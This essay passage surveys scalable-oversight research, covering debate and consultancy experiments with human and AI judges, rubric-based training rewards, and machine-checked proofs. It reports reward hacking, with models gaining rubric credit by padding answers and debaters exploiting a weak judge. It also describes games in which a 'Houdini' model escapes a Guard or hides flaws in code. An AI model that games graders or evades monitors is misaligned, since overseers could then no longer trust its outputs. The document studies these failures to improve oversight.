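The conversations offer some evidence that participants followed this strategy. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference (3.6 against 5.8). The reading questions showed no such pattern. People may also talk for longer about harder questions, so the message counts don't prove that they used the strategy.

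If they did, the benefit should shrink as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things that the model gets wrong. Lay people today rarely know a fact about drug interactions that a leading model doesn't.

### When the model is usually right

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues picked subjects that few participants would know much about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

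Participants first gave their own best guess. They then questioned the model freely, typically for about seven minutes, and answered again. Half of them also read two model-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants more time and access to the web. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

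| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Chat experiment** | |
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| After the conversation | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and the conversation | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| **Web research experiment** | |
| AI answer and web research | 74% |
| AI answer, web research and list of points to check | 73% |
| AI answer alone | 75% |

The conversations helped people a good deal, but in both experiments people would have done at least as well by accepting the AI's answer every time. If a rater does no better than the model and mostly follows its answers, the ratings add little new information, and training on them rewards the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

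Reading both arguments gave no significant advantage overall, but people who had read both were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers had not planned the test in advance, but those questions are the cases where a developer needs human judgement.

Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so participants had little misleading advice to resist. In another 40, they either drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Contradictions help only if models produce them, and RLHF made the arguments in Wen's reading experiment more consistent even when they were wrong.

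The list of points to check did not help, and it was slightly harmful among the first 67 freelancers. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people, who did the research without an AI answer to start from, averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to tell us much about the general effect of AI help, but the range of their scores suggests that some non-experts are far better researchers than others.

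### Confirmation bias

The freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. Confirmation bias can sustain a belief from any source, unlike automation bias, which concerns trust in machines.

Most wrong answers contain many true statements. A freelancer who looked up three of them and found them accurate might well have trusted the conclusion more, even though it depended on a fourth that they had not checked. The same risk applies to the earlier example of the asymmetrical mole.

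On average, the research still moved people towards the truth, because it made them more confident in the AI, which was usually right. But on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, the research made the error harder to correct.

The experiment already included two obvious remedies. Participants recorded their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer. This might help doctors, but a non-expert's first opinion on a surgical question is often little better than a guess, so it gives little protection. The last 39 freelancers could also earn $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers rose too.

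These results also bear on whether non-experts make mistakes because they lack time or because they lack knowledge. Twenty minutes and a search engine are far more than most raters get, yet these participants were wrong on about a quarter of the questions that experts had settled. More time might have helped, but few of the freelancers who were allowed more than 20 minutes used it.

### How debate works

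Giving people arguments for both answers is a simple form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. In a debate, two copies of a model each argue for one of two candidate answers to a question. They then read each other's arguments and reply, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. If developers use debate for training, they reward the copy that convinced the judge.

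The debate proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. In the earlier example of two medicines that are dangerous together, the opposing copy of the model can name the interaction, which gives a lay rater one specific claim to check. If false answers regularly lose in this way, the model does best by telling the truth.

But the argument can fail if the copy defending the bad advice also names a specific danger in the good advice, because a rater who can't tell a serious interaction from a trivial one may not know which objection matters more. It can also fail if both copies share the same misconception.

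Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. As in ordinary RLHF, the judge hears only one side.

Early experiments with this comparison used the QuALITY stories, which debaters could read and quote but judges couldn't read. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made judges less accurate by getting them to agree more often. Both results seem to favour debate, but in a setting where debaters could supply evidence that the judges lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger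 Models* that the advantage tends to weaken when judges can see the passage. The early results may therefore not carry over to medical advice, where a judge may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that debate may beat it only because a judge in consultancy hears just the wrong side half the time. If the model instead chooses which answer to defend, the judge can score very well without providing any oversight, by always believing the model, because current models usually choose the right answer.

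They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

score difference = log(judge's belief in a true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in a false answer when the model argues for it)

If the judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 and a false one 0.6, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.29. Using this difference as the reward in the first section's formula, with β at 0.25, would roughly triple the odds of the true answer. A negative difference would train the model to give false answers. In a small test on 100 primary-school maths problems with a weak AI judge, debate produced the largest difference, while consultancy did worse than the judge answering without help.

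### People judging ten discoveries

The most recent experiment with human judges does not hide any documents from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In a pair about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

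Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence in it. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. Each person saw only one debate. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
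| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, and consultancy brought no improvement. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but this second gain was not significant and could easily be due to chance.

The debate group's percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before and 53 after. These people started below chance, so part of the improvement was giving up a false belief and returning to even odds. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance or the consultancy group's 48.8%. When Carro and colleagues added judgements from people who had read a debate before a group discussion, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is more convincing. In either case, roughly two people in five still chose the false statement.

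After a debate, non-experts' confidence was a useful guide to whether their judgements were correct. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time and made up 28% of the total. A developer could accept only those and send the rest to an expert, but would still accept some wrong judgements and need an expert for the other 72%.

Accuracy improved more when the researchers combined individual judgements into group votes, rising from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, or from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. This fits the earlier arithmetic of majority votes, since debate had raised individual accuracy above 50%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

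AI judges gave mixed results. When not told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that could be chance. Training requires far more judgements than people can supply, but a developer can't assume that a cheap model will respond to a debate as people do.

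### Debate as a source of training rewards

Elasky and colleagues asked when debate helps a weaker AI judge give a stronger model accurate rewards. In their version of debate, one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its verdict and reasons. The judge then labeled the solution right or wrong, and hidden tests or an answer key showed whether the label was correct. For comparison, they also had the first model defend its solution without a critic.

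They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judges who checked, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
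| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the three pairs at the top of the table and made no significant difference to the other two. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. For these three pairs, debate cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points with little change in how often judges rejected correct solutions. Reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections, because a false positive rewards the model for a wrong answer.

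Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to test. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show how much each condition matters.

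If the explanation is right, debate will be hard to use with lay raters. A leading medical model would easily meet the first condition, because it can find errors that a lay person can't. The second is harder to meet, because testing a medical objection often takes training that the rater lacks. Debate is most likely to work when the rater can settle an objection by looking up a single fact. The critic's opening message produced nearly all of the benefit and later rounds added almost nothing, so a developer might get most of the value of debate by asking the critic for one specific objection to each answer.

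The researchers scored the labels but did not train a model on them. Carro and colleagues cite two teams that did train models using debate, with encouraging but incomplete results. Wells and colleagues (2026) used debate with a weaker AI judge to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI ratings.

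### How close this comes to an expert

AI help can make non-experts much more accurate than they are alone, but none of these experiments showed that it makes them as good as experts. Bowman's participants came closest, but they were compared with published estimates of expert performance, not with real experts. Recchia's freelancers did no better than the AI they were checking, and Carro's judges did worse on questions chosen to catch false beliefs. None of the three experiments had experts do the same task under the same conditions, so we can't calculate the exact remaining gap from them.

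Part of the gap lies in seeing why an answer is wrong. A person can reject a wrong answer for a mistaken reason, and the same reason may lead to the wrong verdict next time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides collections of correct and flawed solutions in which experts marked the errors. Researchers can use these to check whether a judge or an AI critic has found the real problem. The table compares the best of the tested models with human experts. F1 measures how well each separated correct material from flawed material, and 1 is a perfect score.

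| Material | Separating correct from flawed (F1), best model | Experts | Identifying the actual error, best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |

The first row compares the model with a single clinician on questions the researchers chose for their difficulty, against a standard set by several clinicians. In the surgery row, the best model did about as well as the majority vote of three clinicians. These models date from 2025, and today's are stronger. GPT-4o often recognized that a solution was flawed but couldn't locate the flaw, which would make it a poor critic for a lay judge.

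These scores suggest that leading models could already supply good medical and legal objections. The weak point would then be the non-expert, who has to decide whether to believe the objections. The scores also raise a problem for sandwiching, which needs an expert who knows more than the model. When a model matches a panel of surgeons, the experts checking its work can no longer be sure of catching its mistakes.

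Non-experts do much better when they have the missing information themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a form of sandwiching in which users described a website they wanted. The system split the job into many small choices and let users answer "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5, the resulting specification met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Most of the users were simulated, and an AI did most of the grading. The method suits questions about what a person wants, such as which side effects a patient would rather live with, but it can't tell them whether a treatment works.

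### A wider gap between judge and model

A method that works with today's models might fail once the model is much more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between AI models. One player, the Guard, tries to keep control, and the other, called Houdini, tries to escape it. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles, calculated as in chess:

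P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and about one game in eleven when Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

The effect of extra ability depended on the game. In debate, better judges won more often, while better debaters gained almost nothing. In a game where an attacker (Houdini) hides a flaw in a computer program and a defender (the Guard) looks for it, extra ability helped the attacker much more than the defender. More capable attackers did better because they more often wrote a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better. This trend is still unfavourable for software security.

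Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people bridged a large gap in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so ten stages that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 35% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of stages when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

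| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate at this gap is far higher than the rest, but less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The success rates fell further as the gap grew. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. A real gap in ability would usually come with harder questions.

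Only models took part in these games, in roles the researchers had assigned, so the percentages can't predict how well a person would supervise a medical chatbot. But the direction of the results fits the human experiments. Bowman's participants could add knowledge to a model that answered 57% of the exam questions correctly, while Recchia's could add almost nothing to one that was right 75% of the time on subjects they didn't know.

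Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using oversight protocols like these in production. They make the point in passing and don't describe a systematic search. Laboratories also publish little about how they collect their ratings, so one could be using debate or AI critics without outsiders knowing.

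## Professional marking criteria and machine-checked proofs

A person with no legal training usually can't tell whether a defence strategy is sound, but can check whether an answer cites a particular case. Rubrics rely on checks like the second. Professionals write a list of criteria for each question, and a less knowledgeable person, or more often a language model, marks answers against it. The expert then does the difficult thinking once per question instead of once per answer. In mathematics, a stricter check is possible because a program can verify every step of a proof without a rater.

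### Criteria from lawyers and financial professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions on law and 600 on finance, with criteria for marking the answers. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplied Ziegler's raters in 2019, but this time the contributors were 182 professionals. The law contributors had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. They took the questions from their own work or from what clients ask them, and wrote 47% of the law questions from a non-expert's point of view.

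The person who wrote each question also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for it, for a total of 19,356. Every criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to mark it. Including that information lets a marker without the writer's training use the list. The writers gave each criterion one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and +10 within the range for that level.

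A second professional reviewed and edited each rubric, and other professionals later judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed that it was in 93.9% of cases, which leaves about one disputed criterion for a law question with the median 17 criteria. They judged only the criteria in each rubric, not whether its author had left any out or weighted them sensibly.

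### Marking one answer

One of the questions comes from a New Hampshire lawyer whose client used a phone to film a police officer searching the client's house without a warrant. The officer arrested the client in the driveway, and the client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer wants the best defence before trial. The table applies seven of the rubric's criteria to an invented answer.

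| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the constitutional right to record police on duty in public | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the prevailing case in that federal circuit | +10 | No | 0 |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment doesn't plead a knowing mental state | +9 | Yes | 9 |
| Says the search was potentially illegal without a warrant | +6 | Yes | 6 |
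| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | No | 0 |
| Mentions defences such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial | −8 to −10 | Yes | −9 |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −4 to −7 | No | 0 |

The ranges are those for "critically detrimental" and "detrimental" criteria, and the −9 is the middle of the first range. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

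which here is (25 − 9) / 38, or 42%. Without the penalty it would be 66%.

An answer earns 6 points for noticing that the search may have been illegal, but loses at least 8 if it also mentions suppression of evidence. That penalty is one lawyer's opinion. The lawyer presumably thought that motions to suppress evidence distract from the constitutional defence, but another defence lawyer might want to hear about them.

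OpenAI's language model o4-mini marks the answers one criterion at a time. In 2025 the best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law, falling to 39% and 37% on the harder half of the questions. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* gives newer results for law. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 61.6%, but GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4%, no better than the 49.9% of the much older GPT-5 Pro.

Either AI has improved far less at legal advice than at mathematics, or the test partly measures something else, such as how many of one lawyer's points an answer happens to cover. Many criteria reward useful extras, so an answer can score 50% without half its advice being wrong. Scale AI published the questions and their criteria, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. The company kept a private set to watch for this.

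### How well model graders match professionals

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark answers to 101 of the questions and compared their marks with o4-mini's. Other researchers have made similar comparisons. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for financial information, used eight finance experts and 50 marked items. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had medical experts judge 743 answers as correct or incorrect. Both these experts and the model grader worked from the official answer rather than a rubric. The table measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

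| Material | Grader | Grader and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | o4-mini | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *FinFIRST* | GLM-5.1 | 0.82 | Not given |
| Polish medical exams | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.65 | 0.92 |

In PRBench, the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. This is limited evidence of success because the experts didn't agree very closely, even on criteria meant to be objective. The higher figure in *FinFIRST* comes from a small sample, and its experts settled their disagreements before the comparison, which removed some of the noise.

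In the Polish study, the model was clearly a poorer judge than another medical expert. The 0.92 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from 15 shared answers and the researchers had dropped one expert for disagreeing on them, but the gap is still large. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the model accepted 270. With the kappa of 0.649, these totals imply that the model accepted about 83 answers that an expert had rejected and rejected about 33 that an expert had accepted. Its false positive rate was therefore about 16%, and experts had rejected nearly a third of the answers it accepted.

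Lasik and colleagues then looked at what graders miss. They took 74 cases in which seven other model graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all reached the same verdict and one expert disagreed. A senior physician discarded three cases because the official answer was medically out of date, then sorted the rest by type, with some fitting more than one type.

| Feature of the answer | Cases | Rejected by the expert |
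|---|---|---|
| Expected content present, but with an error in unnecessary extra material | 14 | 14 |
| Medical terms that don't exist | 14 | 12 |
| Medical terms misspelled or miswritten | 10 | 9 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 4 |
| A valid reading of the question that the official answer didn't anticipate | 20 | 1 |

The first row is the most worrying because the graders found the expected content and passed the answer, although something else in it was wrong. A patient who reads the correct diagnosis followed by a false statement about treatment may act on both. More such graders would not have helped, since all seven made the same mistake. In the last row, graders made the opposite mistake and marked down sensible answers for not matching the key, though 13 of those 20 cases came from the expert the researchers had dropped.

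These cases can't show how often graders fail, because the researchers chose them for showing disagreement. The rate probably depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched experts' labels 86.5% of the time on one legal dataset and 47% on another.

### From marks to a training reward

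*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubric scores in place of a reward model trained on comparisons. For each question, the language model writes 16 answers. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer against that question's weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Training then makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely and those that score below it less likely.

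In one medical question, a 65 kg patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the model has to give the sodium bicarbonate dose for the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. The table shows how two invented answers score under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training: 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

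| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer: 150 mEq, a partial dose because rapid correction is risky | Full calculation, recommending all 780 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Interprets the base deficit (the 40 in the formula) | 0.3 | No | No |
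| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 5.3 | 49% | 32%, or 45% with a lenient grader |

A complete and safe answer would score 100%, so the reward favours such answers. Among imperfect answers, though, a lenient grader would score one that gives five times the recommended dose only four points below the safe one. Because the weights are added together, good working can make up for a dangerous conclusion. A developer could avoid this by giving zero to any answer that fails the dose criterion.

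Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table shows scores on 1,000 of the conversations after different kinds of training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A single mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A single mark out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model from the question alone | 32.0% |
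| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models given a reference answer wrote criteria that worked about as well as the physicians'. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and let a model turn it into a checklist. Criteria written without a reference were less useful. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found much the same with newer models that saw only the question. Editing answers to satisfy every model-written criterion barely raised their scores on the physicians' criteria, and did not raise them at all for one of the three models that wrote criteria. Editing answers to fail the model-written criteria did lower their scores on the physicians' criteria. Such rubrics seem better at detecting a decline in quality than at guiding improvement.

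Model-written criteria can also repeat a mistake in the question. A chemistry question in the training data refers to "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. An answer that said immulcifiers don't exist could lose those points.

### Satisfying the criteria without answering well

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini both to award the training rewards and to mark its main HealthBench results. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this arrangement with human raters. The gain on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but more reassuring, because those are marked against a fixed answer key.

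In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another team at Scale AI (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the concern applies. They trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as grader and had three much stronger models mark the same answers. At regular intervals, they measured how many of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met were marked as unmet by all three stronger graders. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The rewards kept rising while the stronger graders' marks improved little further.

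GPT-4o-mini's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (as with the half-finished calculation above), when it only implied the required content, and when it was on roughly the right topic. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading reduces this kind of reward hacking.

The better grader did not make the answers good, however. The three strong models compared medical answers from the model trained with that grader against the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) than the original's but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

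The likely explanation is that a doctor writing a rubric can list what a good answer should mention but not every false statement it might add. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A model trained on such a rubric gains by saying more, and the rubric doesn't penalise the errors that come with the extra material. The Polish graders also overlooked errors in added material. PRBench does have negative criteria, but each covers one mistake that its author foresaw.

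Every judge in that comparison was a model, and no physician confirmed that the longer answers were worse. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, and they found only a correlation between the one-sided criteria and the decline. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones as the next experiment.

Other papers have proposed fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Dropping criteria can't make training penalise an error that the rubric omits, and repairing the rubric can do so only if a person or model thinks to look for that error.

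### Rewards from automatic checks

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic check amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. If a question has a known answer, the reward is

reward = 1 if the model's answer matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise

and for a program, it is 1 if the code passes its tests. The check costs almost nothing, never tires and pays no attention to a confident tone. It can still reward the wrong thing. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a program can pass weak tests, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing only the two easiest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria against spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would let through.

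A proof checker closes this gap by examining every step. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms by fixed rules of logic. If an author skips a step with a placeholder, Lean reports it. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer, so nobody has to trust the author, whether a person or an AI model.

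Lean guarantees that the statement in a file follows from the axioms and the definitions in the file, but not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative values. Suppose someone wants to prove that a payment system never lets an account go below zero, and records balances as natural numbers. The theorem is then true however much customers spend, and Lean will accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any statement follows from them.

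### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Mathematicians can accept this rate because a failed proof does no harm once someone recognises it as a failure. A chatbot that gave good advice to one patient in eleven would be useless, because patients could not tell whether their advice was good.

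The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, estimates that about 45% of papers, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code. For the other 400 or so, readers have to follow the argument themselves or formalise it. Even where there is code, someone who knows the subject has to confirm that its theorem is the one announced in the paper. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

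OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). A human reader can easily miss a plus in place of a minus, but a proof checker catches this kind of error when it occurs in the middle of an argument. If the wrong sign is in a definition or the theorem statement, though, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong result.

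### What a proved theorem means for encryption

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The Record (December 2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Lean checked the proofs. The mathematics was therefore settled on the day of publication, but it was still unclear what the results meant for people who rely on encryption.

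The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial running times vary widely. With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁶⁴ steps, while n^(2 log₂ n) is 2¹²⁸. If quantum computers ever ran as fast as today's data centres, an attacker could complete the first computation but not the second.

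Cryptographers therefore had to work out whether the theorem covers the problems that real systems use, and how much computation the attack would need at real key sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, did this in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. It expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

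The first of those findings is largely technical, and someone could in principle formalise much of it. But the forecast and the advice weigh a possible future weakness in the new standards against the known vulnerability of older systems to quantum computers, and no theorem can determine how much risk a bank or a hospital should accept. A non-expert could have rerun the Lean check on Anthropic's proofs and still not known whether to change anything.

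### Why most medical and legal answers have no such checker

A proof checker needs a statement precise enough for a machine, and most professional questions aren't stated that precisely. Much of the New Hampshire defence depends on whether the officer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts decide what is reasonable from precedent and the facts of each case, not from axioms, and two competent lawyers can disagree about how a particular judge will rule. If the legal rule were written in Lean, lawyers would dispute the definitions instead.

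In medicine, the main obstacle to machine-checked proof is that the premises come from observation. Lean could verify that a dose follows from a formula, but only evidence from patients can show that the formula is safe, and that evidence changes. The patient may also have a condition that nobody entered. The outcome isn't a reliable check either, because good treatment sometimes fails and people often recover despite bad advice.

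Security is a partial exception because engineers can prove that a program meets a written specification, which rules out whole classes of bugs. The proof doesn't protect against attacks that the specification left out, such as a login with a stolen password.

Parts of a medical or legal answer are easier to check than the whole. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, which would expose many of the fabricated references that Naboulsi counted. It can work out a filing deadline from a date and a rule, or compare a prescription with a list of known interactions. In the bicarbonate question, it can confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780. But a doctor who relied on that calculation alone would give all 780, when clinical judgement is to give about 150. The model can learn this only if someone with that judgement puts it into the reference answer or the rubric.
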